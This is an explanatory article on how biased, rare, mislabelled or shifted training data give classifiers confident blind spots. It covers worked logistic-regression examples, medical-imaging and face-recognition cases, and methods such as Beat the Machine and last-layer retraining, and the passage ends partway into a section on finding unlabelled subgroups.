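# How biased training data create blind spots in classifiers, and how partitioning feature space locates them

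## What is a blind spot of a classifier?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "hate speech" or "benign" for a web page. Its builders collect training data, which are examples with their correct labels, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program until it labels most of those examples correctly. A blind spot is a group of similar inputs on which the trained classifier does much worse than on the rest. Skewed or incomplete training data are a common cause. If the data contain few or no examples of one kind of input, the algorithm has little evidence with which to correct errors on it. Because such inputs are often a small share of the total, the classifier's average accuracy can stay high despite these errors.

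Most classifiers output a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each label, and "confidence" here refers only to that score. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, describe the score as the usual way to convey how uncertain a prediction is. If the scores are accurate, about 90 of every 100 predictions with a score of 0.9 are correct.

The classifier works on measurements of the input, called features. For a film review, these may be the words it contains; for a photograph, they may be whether particular image patches are present. If each feature is a coordinate, every input is a point in a feature space, and inputs with similar measurements lie near each other. A neural network, the usual kind of image classifier today, also computes its own coordinates. Its inner layers turn a photograph into a long vector of numbers, called a representation or embedding. Two photographs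 that differ in nearly every pixel can have representations that lie close together.

### The white dog

The standard example comes from *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016). A classifier is trained to tell cats from dogs, using data in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. The features include nose shape, whiskers, eye shape and coat colour. Colour alone separates the two classes perfectly in these data, so the learning algorithm may use only colour. If it does, the classifier will label a white dog a cat with high confidence, and will repeat the error on other white dogs.

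The features needed for the right answer in this example were available, since a white dog still has a dog's nose, but the algorithm could fit the training data without them. The failure appears only when the inputs the classifier receives in use differ from the training data. According to Lakkaraju and colleagues, such a mismatch can come from bias in how people collected the data, a change of time or place, or a subtle shift in what the task means.

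### Confident errors and blind spots

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) applied two terms from a well-known remark by Donald Rumsfeld to classifiers. A known unknown is an input that the classifier gets wrong with low confidence, so a person can see from the score that the case is doubtful and check it. An unknown unknown, like the white dog, is an input that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, so anyone relying on the score will probably miss the error.

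The threshold for a "high" score is a convention, and for two-class problems researchers have typically set it at 0.65. In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette (2018) object that if the scores are accurate, 35% of predictions with a score of 0.65 should be wrong, so finding errors at about that rate doesn't reveal a problem with the classifier. They argue that searches should focus on overconfidence, which they define as the difference between the score and the actual rate of correct answers. If a classifier gives a group of inputs scores around 0.95 but gets only 60% of them right, it is overconfident by 35 percentage points on that group. Their argument seems correct, and it means that one confident error proves little, since even a score of 0.99 allows for one mistake in a hundred.

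*A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) describes a blind spot as a region of the feature space in which the classifier makes systematic, high-confidence errors. In the paper's diagram, low-confidence errors lie, as one would expect, along the decision boundary, the line at which the predicted label changes. The blind spots lie well inside the territory of one class. Because a blind spot covers a whole kind of input, identifying one takes more evidence than a single mistake. One error suggests that the region exists but doesn't show its extent, and five nearly identical errors add little to the first. Measuring the extent requires errors from different parts of the region.

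*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blind spot as a subset of the data, united by a concept that a person can understand, on which an image classifier performs significantly worse. This definition leaves out confidence. The white dogs qualify under either definition, but the wider one seems more useful in general, since a kind of input with a 40% error rate is a problem however confident the classifier is. It also makes clear that a classifier can be right about some members of a blind spot.

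Recent image classifiers still have groups of this sort. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups images by shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. For one group in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the classifier got nine of the ten images that showed the group's pattern most strongly wrong. Of these ten, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair. Because the sample is very small and was selected this way, 90% is not an estimate of the error rate for blond men in general. The error rate in such top-ten sets was well above the dataset average in every case except for one type of network on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images.

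### Why ordinary checks miss them

People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled examples that were not used to train it. If one kind of input makes up 1% of the test set, and the classifier gets all of it wrong but 97% of the rest right, its accuracy is still about 96%. People can't tell from that figure alone that the classifier fails on every input of that kind.

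That case is favourable because the test set contains the kind of example the classifier gets wrong. Often, though, the builders draw the test set from the same collection as the training data, so whatever is missing from one is missing from the other. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Panos Ipeirotis called this the "closed world" assumption, meaning that the available data are taken to represent the whole world. Most performance measures rely on it. The colour rule can score perfectly on a cat-and-dog test set that has no white dogs.

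Another common practice is to have people check the predictions with the lowest scores. Active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labelling, relies heavily on this strategy. The strategy is reasonable because, as Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* notes, confidence correlates with performance, so most people would look for errors among the low scores. In the same page's example, a person verifies the label of a cat photograph only if the model's score is uncertain. White dogs with high cat scores would be the last photographs to reach a person.

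How much a search of the least confident predictions misses depends on the classifier. Lakkaraju and colleagues found that such a search did worse than their own guided search on their cat and dog images. Maurer and Bennette later examined four datasets of the same kind and found more mixed results. Two classifiers of sentences about films were most overconfident at fairly low scores, where a least-confident search would do well. A classifier of Amazon reviews and one of cat and dog images were most overconfident at high scores, where it would do badly. Someone who has only the scores cannot tell in advance which case applies.

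### Beat the Machine

The systematic study of these errors began largely with a problem in advertising. Companies did not want their advertisements to appear beside hate speech or pornography, and Attenberg and colleagues worked with data from AdSafe Media, a firm that offered protection against this. The lecture slides *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011) describe how the team had earlier paid people online to find example pages for training. After a while, the new pages resembled the old ones and the classifier stopped improving. It did extremely well in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the collection for testing, but it misclassified pages unlike any in the collection with high confidence.

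These failures don't come to light in the normal running of such a system. When a bank misses a fraudulent card payment, the customer eventually complains, but when a classifier passes a page of hate speech as benign, usually nobody reports it. Random checks are a very slow way to find these errors. Attenberg and colleagues put hate speech at less than 0.1% of web pages and assumed a classifier that is right 95% of the time on each class. (The paper prints "95% error rate", which must be a slip, since the figures only work for 95% accuracy.) Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 would contain hate speech, and the classifier would pass one of them as benign. While looking for that page, checkers would also come across about 1,000 false alarms.

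The team turned the search into a game. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, submitted web addresses that they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each real error. Trusted human judges decided the true label.

In the first version, players had to wait between a few minutes and a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the team added an immediate display of the classifier's output. Players then looked for the easy errors, harmless pages classified as hateful, although the team mainly wanted hateful pages classified as harmless. Some cheated by submitting random addresses and insisting that the classification was wrong. The team then split the game into two tasks, one for each type of error, and tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence score. Errors with scores near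 100% earned the full bonus, and less confident errors earned proportionally less.

For comparison, student interns inspected a sample of pages. The team divided the range of scores into bins of equal width and drew the same number of pages at random from each. This over-samples low scores and so finds more errors than plain random sampling would. The interns found errors in 16% of the pages they inspected for the adult-content classifier and 9% for the hate-speech classifier. Among the pages that players submitted, the error rates were above 25% and 27%.

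These rates are not strictly comparable, because players saw the classifier's prediction before they submitted a page, and the count may leave out pages that they tried and dropped. The severity of the errors is more informative. A quarter of the errors that players found were pages that the classifier had labeled benign with 100% confidence, whereas most of the interns' errors were close to the decision boundary.

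The observation with the most lasting influence was that the errors the players found followed patterns. To test this, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model to separate objectionable pages from harmless ones, using only pages the players had found. It reached fairly high accuracy in cross-validation, which would be hard to explain if the errors were unrelated. A model trained on the interns' pages did less well. Each model also performed poorly on the other's training pages, so the two searches had apparently reached different parts of the feature space.

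There are two reasons to discount this somewhat. First, the true label of every page the old classifier got wrong is the opposite of the label it gave, so a new model could do well by learning the old rule in reverse. The poor results on the interns' errors count against that explanation, though not decisively, because near misses are hard for any model. Second, Ipeirotis reported that once players found a hole they kept probing it, with pornography in several languages as his example, so some of the likeness among the errors may reflect how people search. Still, the holes existed, and players could return to one and find more errors in it.

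Ipeirotis also reported that finding the blind spots did not fix them, as the team could not add the errors to the existing classifier without making it perform worse. Several companies had nevertheless deployed the method at industrial scale, according to the abstract of the 2015 journal version, which the University of Utah reproduces in a bibliography.

### Measuring error region by region

Beat the Machine relied on people to imagine what the training data lacked. If errors of one kind lie close together, a computer can do part of that work by partitioning the feature space, which means dividing the inputs into groups of similar members. One can then obtain true labels for some or all of each group and compare the groups' error rates. A group with a rate far above the rest is a candidate blind spot.

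Lakkaraju and colleagues did this with a real version of their example, a classifier trained on photographs in which all of the dogs and none of the cats were black. Three of the groups in their partition were white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. Their search makes a limited number of label requests, directing them to where earlier requests have found errors. It requested labels often for both groups of dogs and seldom for the white cats, because the colour rule was failing on brown dogs as well as white ones.

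## How do skewed or missing training examples make a classifier confidently wrong?

Training a classifier means reducing its loss, a number that falls as the classifier gives higher probability to the correct labels. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the classifier in the direction that most quickly lowers the average loss over all the training examples. Inputs outside the training data have no effect on this average, and a small group of inputs has only a small effect. A blind spot can therefore form when a group is missing from the training data or rare in it. Wrong labels on the group can also cause one, as can a change in the inputs after training.

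### A group is absent

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, can reproduce the white-dog error. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a logit, z, which it converts to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 5 gives 99.3%, and −5 gives 0.7%.

Suppose each animal has two features. Colour is +3 for black and −3 for white, and shape is +1 for a dog's shape and −1 for a cat's. The training dogs, all black, are at (3, 1), and the cats, here all white, are at (−3, −1). Dogs have the label y = +1 and cats y = −1. For an example with features x, a step of gradient descent changes the weights by an amount proportional to

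(probability currently given to the wrong label) × y × x.

For both dogs and cats, y × x equals (3, 1). If the weights start at zero, every step moves them in that direction, so the colour weight is always three times the shape weight.

When the weights reach 1.5 and 0.5, a black dog has a logit of 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, so the classifier labels it "dog" with 99.3% confidence. A white dog, at (−3, 1), has a logit of 1.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 1 = −4, so the classifier labels it "cat" with 98.2% confidence. Further training makes the classifier more confident in this error. If the weights double, the white dog's logit falls to −8 and the confidence in "cat" rises to 99.97%. Colour and shape always indicate the same class in the training data, so no example raises one weight while lowering the other.

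The classifier's confidence also depends on how the features are coded. Colour is coded three times as large as shape, so it gets three times the weight and has nine times the influence on the logit. If both features had size 1, the white dog's logit would be exactly 0 and the classifier would report 50%, making the white dog a known unknown. The missing white dogs leave the weights undetermined, and the larger coding of colour then leads to a confident error.

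*ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes missing associations, where a pattern that belongs to a class never appears in that class's training examples, from misleading associations, where a pattern appears much more often with another class. Both apply to the white dog.

Training data can leave out groups because of how the images are collected. *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* (2018) describes selection bias, in which collectors tend to include certain types of image, and capture bias, in which the way they take pictures favours certain poses or lighting. One classifier's blind spot can also pass into the next one's training data. People who assemble collections of faces often start by running face-detection software over a large set of images, which leaves out any face the software misses. According to an analysis cited in the same paper, Labeled Faces in the Wild,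 a widely used collection, was 78% male and 85% white.

### A group is rare

Now suppose that 1% of the training examples are white dogs with the correct label. For a white dog, y × x is (−3, 1), so it pushes the colour weight down and the shape weight up. At the start, the classifier gives every example a 50% chance of being wrong, and the average step is

½ × [0.99 × (3, 1) + 0.01 × (−3, 1)] = (1.47, 0.5).

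Without the white dogs it would be (1.5, 0.5). Including them makes the colour weight grow 2% more slowly and doesn't change how fast the shape weight grows, so the classifier starts out with nearly the same wrong rule.

Later in training, as the classifier becomes confident and correct on the ordinary animals, their contribution to each step shrinks towards zero, while each white dog still contributes almost its full amount. With small steps, the white dogs' logit keeps falling until the ordinary animals reach a logit of about 4.4, or 98.8% confidence. At that point a white dog's logit is about −3.1, so the classifier still labels it "cat" with a little over 95% confidence. The white dogs' logit then rises slowly and crosses zero only after about ten times as much training as the ordinary animals needed to reach a logit of 5 in the data without white dogs.

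The error does eventually disappear. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that when a straight boundary can separate the classes, linear networks converge to the one farthest from the nearest training points. With even a few white dogs in the data, that boundary depends on shape alone. But someone who watches only average performance would probably stop training long before then, because when the white dogs' logit is at its lowest, training accuracy is 99% and the average loss has already fallen by about 94%.

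Real data show that rarity is only part of the explanation. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall. It detected only 91.1% of cervical fractures (13% of cases) and 90.0% of subtle-looking fractures (6%). Subtrochanteric fractures were rarer still (5%), but it detected 95.7% of them, although this figure rests on only 29 cases. In a collection of limb X-rays, the network did best on images of metal hardware, which were only about 11% of the abnormal cases. A classifier can therefore do very well on a rare group that is easy to recognise, and rarity seems to hurt mainly when the correct label also depends on something hard to see.

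### The labels are wrong

If people label the white dogs in the training data "cat", then y × x for a white dog becomes (3, −1). These examples strengthen the colour weight and weaken the shape weight. After long training, the classifier uses colour alone and labels a white dog "cat" exactly as confidently as it labels a black dog "dog". Training longer or collecting more examples from the same labellers doesn't help. If the same people label the test set, the errors count as correct.

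Random labelling mistakes are less harmful. Suppose labellers mislabel 30% of the white dogs at random. A classifier that matches those labels well will call white dogs "dog" with about 70% confidence, so it is less confident but still right. Such a classifier will be confidently wrong about a group only if most of the group's labels are wrong in the same way.

The limb X-rays give a partial example. Each image was labeled either "normal" or "abnormal", and a radiologist's review found that only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease had been labeled "abnormal". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative disease. Rarity can't explain this gap, because degenerative disease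 was the most common of the reported subgroups, at 43%. Mislabeling may explain it, but the disease's visual signs are also subtle, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, which would make the labels worst for the findings that doctors care about least.

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, deliberately created several of these faults using chest X-rays. To make a group rare, they trained a classifier for enlarged hearts on data in which only 2% of the positive images were taken from the side. To corrupt labels, they flipped 30% of the positive labels on frontal images. They also trained a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on data with a correlation of 0.7 between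 the absence of the condition and the presence of medical devices. Each training run used 1,000 images. They kept only the runs where accuracy differed by at least 10 percentage points between images with and without the chosen attribute, so the experiment gives examples of blind spots that accompanied planted faults but doesn't measure how often such faults do harm. It does suggest that label errors can matter in a small training set even when well under half the labels are wrong.

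### The inputs change after training

Training data that represent a classifier's inputs well when training ends may represent them poorly a year later. If white dogs become common only after the cat-and-dog classifier is in use, a white dog still gets −4, by the same calculation as for a group absent from the training data. But in this case the builders could not have found the gap by inspecting their data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give the medical examples of new treatments that leave new marks on images and diseases that nobody had seen when the labelling scheme was written.

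The change can show up in the classifier's output, for instance as a fall in average confidence, only if it affects features that the classifier uses. Shah and colleagues point out that if a network ignores a feature completely, its scores stay the same however much that feature changes, so monitoring methods based on those scores may miss the shift.

### Why networks rely on simple features

In the logistic example, colour dominates because its numbers are larger. Neural networks compute their own features, so something else must explain why they often rely on the equivalent of colour rather than shape. One explanation is simplicity bias, which means that standard training tends to find simple rules first and often stops there.

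Shah and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which they could measure simplicity exactly. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the classes using that feature. The simplest feature needs only one threshold. For harder features, positive and negative examples alternate in five or seven bands, so the boundary needs four or six pieces. Their networks could learn the banded features when the simple feature was missing. When both were present and each predicted the label perfectly, the networks relied entirely on the simple one. Randomizing the values of all the banded features left the networks' scores essentially unchanged, even with 249 banded features and one simple feature. For a network with one hidden layer, they also proved that the weight on the simple feature grows far larger than the weight on a three-band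 feature.

In the next experiment, each image had a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph, with a zero always accompanying a car and a one always accompanying a truck. Four standard types of image network reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. One of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone, but once trained on the combined images, the networks gave the same scores whatever photograph appeared with the digit.

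If a network uses only the digit and not the photograph, it classifies a zero stacked on a truck as a car and gives it the high score typical of that class. Ideally, confidence would fall when informative features disagree, but it can't if the network has learned only one of them.

Another of their experiments shows that a few counterexamples may not fix the problem. They made the simple feature slightly unreliable, so that it predicted only 95% of labels, and left the seven-band features perfect. The networks still relied on the simple feature, reaching 94% to 95% accuracy on new data and 98% to nearly 100% on the training data. The gap suggests that the networks memorised the exceptions without learning the feature that would have explained them. In the logistic example, long training on a few white dogs eventually produces the right rule, but these results suggest that a neural network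 can fit the white dogs in its training data and still get new ones wrong.

How far this extends to natural data is less certain. Shah and colleagues present the wider claim as a conjecture. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. This strengthens the theory, but modern image classifiers have many layers. It seems safest to treat extreme simplicity bias as a possible effect that helps to explain shortcuts, rather than as a property of every network.

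### Confidence far from the training data

Logistic regression can be very confident about inputs that resemble nothing in the training data, because its confidence depends on their distance from the decision boundary. A point can be very far from both the boundary and the data. For example, multiplying the white dog's features by ten gives the point (−30, 10), which is far from every training example and has a logit of −40.

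Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of neural networks behaves the same way. The units in a ReLU network pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the feature space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to the distance, so the confidence approaches 100%. This holds for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't prevent it.

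The theorem assumes inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded. The experiments in the same paper are a better guide for images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, had an average confidence of 0.95 on new photographs of the same kind. Its average was 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, and 0.83 on blurred random noise. When a network has no evidence favoring any of the ten classes, its confidence should be about 0.10.

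Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by also training networks on noise images and penalising confident answers on them. Average confidence on house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on the original task, but it stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, another set of object photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that adding an extra class can rule out arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. For ReLU networks, the extra class dominates the original ones as inputs move away from that data.

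These remedies address only part of the problem, because some blind spots lie close to the training data. The white dog at (−3, 1) is exactly as far from the origin as the training animals, and it is close to the white cats. The failure to reduce confidence on CIFAR-100 suggests that realistic images of unfamiliar things are hard to separate from familiar ones with this method. Blind spots that matter in practice, such as an unusual kind of fracture, are also likely to lie close to the training data.

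### What happened in real classifiers

Ideally, researchers would show that skewed data caused a blind spot by retraining the same classifier on data without the skew and checking whether the errors went away. The evidence in the best-known cases is less direct.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The paper also reports that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two public face benchmarks. The companies' own training data may have been different, so these percentages don't establish the cause of the errors, though people sometimes cite them as the cause. The gap in error rates is well established for the systems as they were in 2018, but its link to skewed training data is a plausible inference.

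*Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* followed this up by testing face detectors from Microsoft, Google, IBM and Face++ on computer-generated faces that varied in skin tone, age, pose and expression. All four detectors missed darker faces more often and, to a lesser extent, older-looking ones. IBM's detector had the smallest skew, and the paper concludes from this that IBM's improvements after *Gender Shades* had worked and that attention to training data can greatly reduce bias. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the study compares different companies' products rather than one product before and after a change in its training data, and none of the companies had published a detailed description of its training data.

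The chest-drain case comes closer to identifying the cause. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, so it shows that someone has already found the condition. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. For pneumothorax, its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, so the treated cases largely determined the overall AUC. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, so the network performed worse on the patients who most needed it.

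The team inferred from these figures that the network used drains as a shortcut, but they did not retrain it. A later paper, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), provides better evidence. Its pneumothorax classifiers gave higher scores to images with drains in two datasets and for both sexes, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. More obvious disease in patients with drains would not explain the higher scores for patients without the condition. The source of the shortcut is still uncertain. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the labels in the 112,120-image collection came from written reports, not from a check of each image, and that some images taken after treatment still had positive labels. The network may have learned partly from wrong labels as well as from a skewed mix of patients.

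Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, used three sets of images, each of 130 moles or melanomas, to test how the violet ink that surgeons draw on skin affects a network that detects skin cancer. According to the abstract, the network was approved as a medical device in Europe. According to Healio's news report on the study, *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the markings raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly increased false alarms on harmless moles. The results support the claim that ink affects the score. This is probably because doctors mark suspicious lesions, so ink and melanoma appeared together in the training images, but that explanation is an inference.

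The harm from this shortcut depends on the patients. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes another network whose developers left images with markings in their data. They considered the risk small because every lesion in their study needed removal, so there were no benign moles to misclassify.

Balancing the test set is a more thorough way to test what a classifier relies on. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* trained networks on 17,587 X-rays. From the image alone, a network could identify the scanner model perfectly and predict fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 on test images chosen so that fracture risk was the same across patient characteristics, and to 0.52, no better than chance, when fracture risk was also balanced across hospital variables. So the network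 had mainly learned patient characteristics and how the hospital had handled the case. This is strong evidence about what the predictions depended on, but showing what the network would otherwise have learned would require retraining it on balanced data.

Recent evaluations have done more to widen the range of systems tested than to explain why they fail. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, evaluated a commercial melanoma classifier in primary care clinics across Australia. This kind of evaluation measures how a finished product performs on actual patients, but tracing its errors to skewed data would also require examining the training images. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* examined models that process both images and text, and found that good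 average accuracy concealed failures on particular diagnoses. The study gave every demographic group the same mix of diagnoses and labels, so that no group would appear to have a high error rate only because its members had conditions that were harder to detect. The main result also held on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, which makes bad labels a less likely explanation, but the link to training data is again an inference.

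### Is the cause the data or the model?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2021 that the common description of biased classifiers as a data problem is incomplete, because a model's design also affects which groups it fails on. The logistic example supports her, since the designer's choice of how to code colour changes the result even when the training animals are the same. With colour coded as ±3, having 1% white dogs in the training data makes almost no difference at first, and white dogs would have to make up more than 44% of the data for the first step to classify them correctly. With colour coded as ±1, 1% is only just enough for the first step to classify them correctly.

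*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a bias towards simple rules can harm one group even when the training data contain the groups in equal numbers and offer no obvious shortcut. The harm arises because one group is more complex for the model to learn than another. If that is right, builders who check only that groups are equally represented will miss some blind spots.

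In this example, model design affects the outcome only because the data leave a choice. If the training set contained black dogs, white dogs, black cats and white cats in equal numbers, colour would predict nothing and its weight would stay at zero, however it was coded. But to balance the set this way, the builders must already know that colour is the feature to balance. Real images also vary in lighting, pose, camera and much else, and *Identifying Bias in AI Using Simulation* points out that a collection balanced by skin type will almost certainly remain unbalanced in some of these other respects.

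The two explanations are compatible, and in most of the real cases nobody has varied the data and the model independently to separate them. A blind spot in a classifier trained on skewed data therefore doesn't prove that the skew caused it, or that adding more of the missing data would remove it.

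## Why do these errors lie close together in a learned representation?

A computer can search for a blind spot only if the inputs in it resemble each other in some measurable way, whether the blind spot comes from the data or the model. Lakkaraju and colleagues state two assumptions behind their search. The first is that errors due to biased training data occupy particular parts of the feature space rather than occurring at random. The second is that the available features distinguish these errors from other inputs, even though the bias kept the classifier from using those features. The white dogs satisfy both assumptions, since they share a colour and a shape, and their shape distinguishes them from white cats.

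If the features carry no information about which predictions are wrong, Lakkaraju and colleagues argue, no search can do better than a random one. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no search algorithm beats any other when their results are averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a classifier confidently labels 1,000 photographs "cat", but 50 of them show dogs and the features carry no information about which 50. Each photograph then has a 5% chance of showing a dog, and finding one dog doesn't help locate the others. Checking 100 photographs in any order will find five dogs on average. If the 50 dogs instead lie in a recognisable group of 100 photographs, a search that has located the group will find a dog in about half the photographs it checks there.

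The second assumption doesn't follow from the first. If colour were the only feature, all white dogs would lie at a single point, which is as concentrated as errors can be. But the white cats would lie at the same point, so a search among white animals would be no better than chance.

### What a gap in accuracy implies

The last layer of a neural network computes each logit as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, so two inputs with nearly the same representation get nearly the same logits. If the network labels one white dog "cat", it will probably give the same label to any other dog whose representation is close by.

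*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) develops this into an argument about subgroups of a class. If two subgroups have the same distribution in the representation, the network must be equally accurate on both, because its predictions depend only on the representation. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the two distributions differ to some degree. Suppose a class has two equally large subgroups, and the network classifies 90% of one and 60% of the other correctly. Then 80% of its errors on the class come from the second subgroup, so separating the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong partly separates the subgroups.

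This argument does not guarantee that the errors form a compact group, since they could be scattered along the whole wrong side of the decision boundary. It also compares inputs with the same true label, so it mainly helps someone who has labels. In the logistic example, white dogs have a logit of −4 and black dogs 5, and colour, the shortcut itself, separates them. A person without labels sees only the photographs that the classifier calls "cat" and has to separate white dogs from white cats, whose logits, −4 and −5, are close together. Telling them apart depends on shape, to which the classifier gives little weight, so it matters a great deal whether a network keeps information that it doesn't use.

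### Do networks keep information that their last layer ignores?

The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on stacked digits and photographs might have discarded the photograph, or represented it but given it no weight in the final layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested which of these happens on similar images. The top half showed a handwritten zero or one. The bottom half determined the label and was harder to classify: it showed a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The top digit agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

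After training, they removed the last layer and fitted a logistic regression to the representation, using images in which every combination of top and bottom appeared equally often. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination the classifier handles worst. When the top digit had always agreed with the label, the original networks scored 0%. With a new last layer, the network for sevens and nines scored 99%. When the digit had agreed only 95% or 99% of the time, the new last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three kinds of image.

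The result for perfect agreement is weaker than it looks. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on the top digits alone, then fitted new last layers in the same way. These networks reached 92.5% accuracy on sevens and nines, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles. Networks trained on whole images did about equally well on clothes and vehicles. So a network can retain some information about the bottom half without having learned to use it, though not much for cars and trucks. Making even 1% of the training data counterexamples seems to change what the network represents a great deal, though it may still give wrong answers.

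Their other main test used Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographs of land birds and water birds onto land or water backgrounds. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on a mismatched background. A network trained on the full set had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, and one trained without those 240 images had 38.4%. When the same birds were shown on plain grey, the two networks scored 93.7% and 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds on grey. Both networks could recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on their predictions. They had previously trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and may have learned to recognise birds there. The networks for the stacked images had no such earlier training, so their results are clearer evidence of what a network learns from biased data.

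Kirichenko and colleagues then used last-layer retraining as a repair on Waterbirds and three other standard datasets. They trained the new last layer on a small set of examples kept out of the original training, with equal numbers from each group.

| Task | Likely shortcut | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird (Waterbirds) | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
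| Blond or not (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences (MultiNLI) | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not (CivilComments) | Mentions of demographic groups | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

In the hair-colour experiment, changing only the last layer removed most of the errors on the worst-performing group. This shows that the representation already contained the information needed to classify these inputs correctly. The method doesn't find blind spots, though, because someone had to know the groups and label examples of them first.

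Later work partly supports the general claim. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2022 follow-up by Izmailov and others, which found that ordinary training produces features highly competitive with those from methods designed to resist shortcuts. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

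Image classifiers tend to go by texture when texture and shape conflict. In an experiment in the original paper, a standard network followed shape in only 21.4% of such cases. Retraining its last layer on images without their natural textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. The standard network apparently represented shape, but much less usefully than it could have.

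### Finding subgroups that nobody has labelled

Last-layer retraining uses labels to pick out the neglected information. An unknown blind spot has no labels, so a search can find it only if that information is prominent enough to make the group stand out. Sohoni and colleagues tested this with a method called GEORGE. It trains a network on broad classes, takes the representation from the second-to-last layer, compresses it to one or two dimensions, and splits each class into clusters. They then compared the clusters with known subgroups whose labels they had not given GEORGE.

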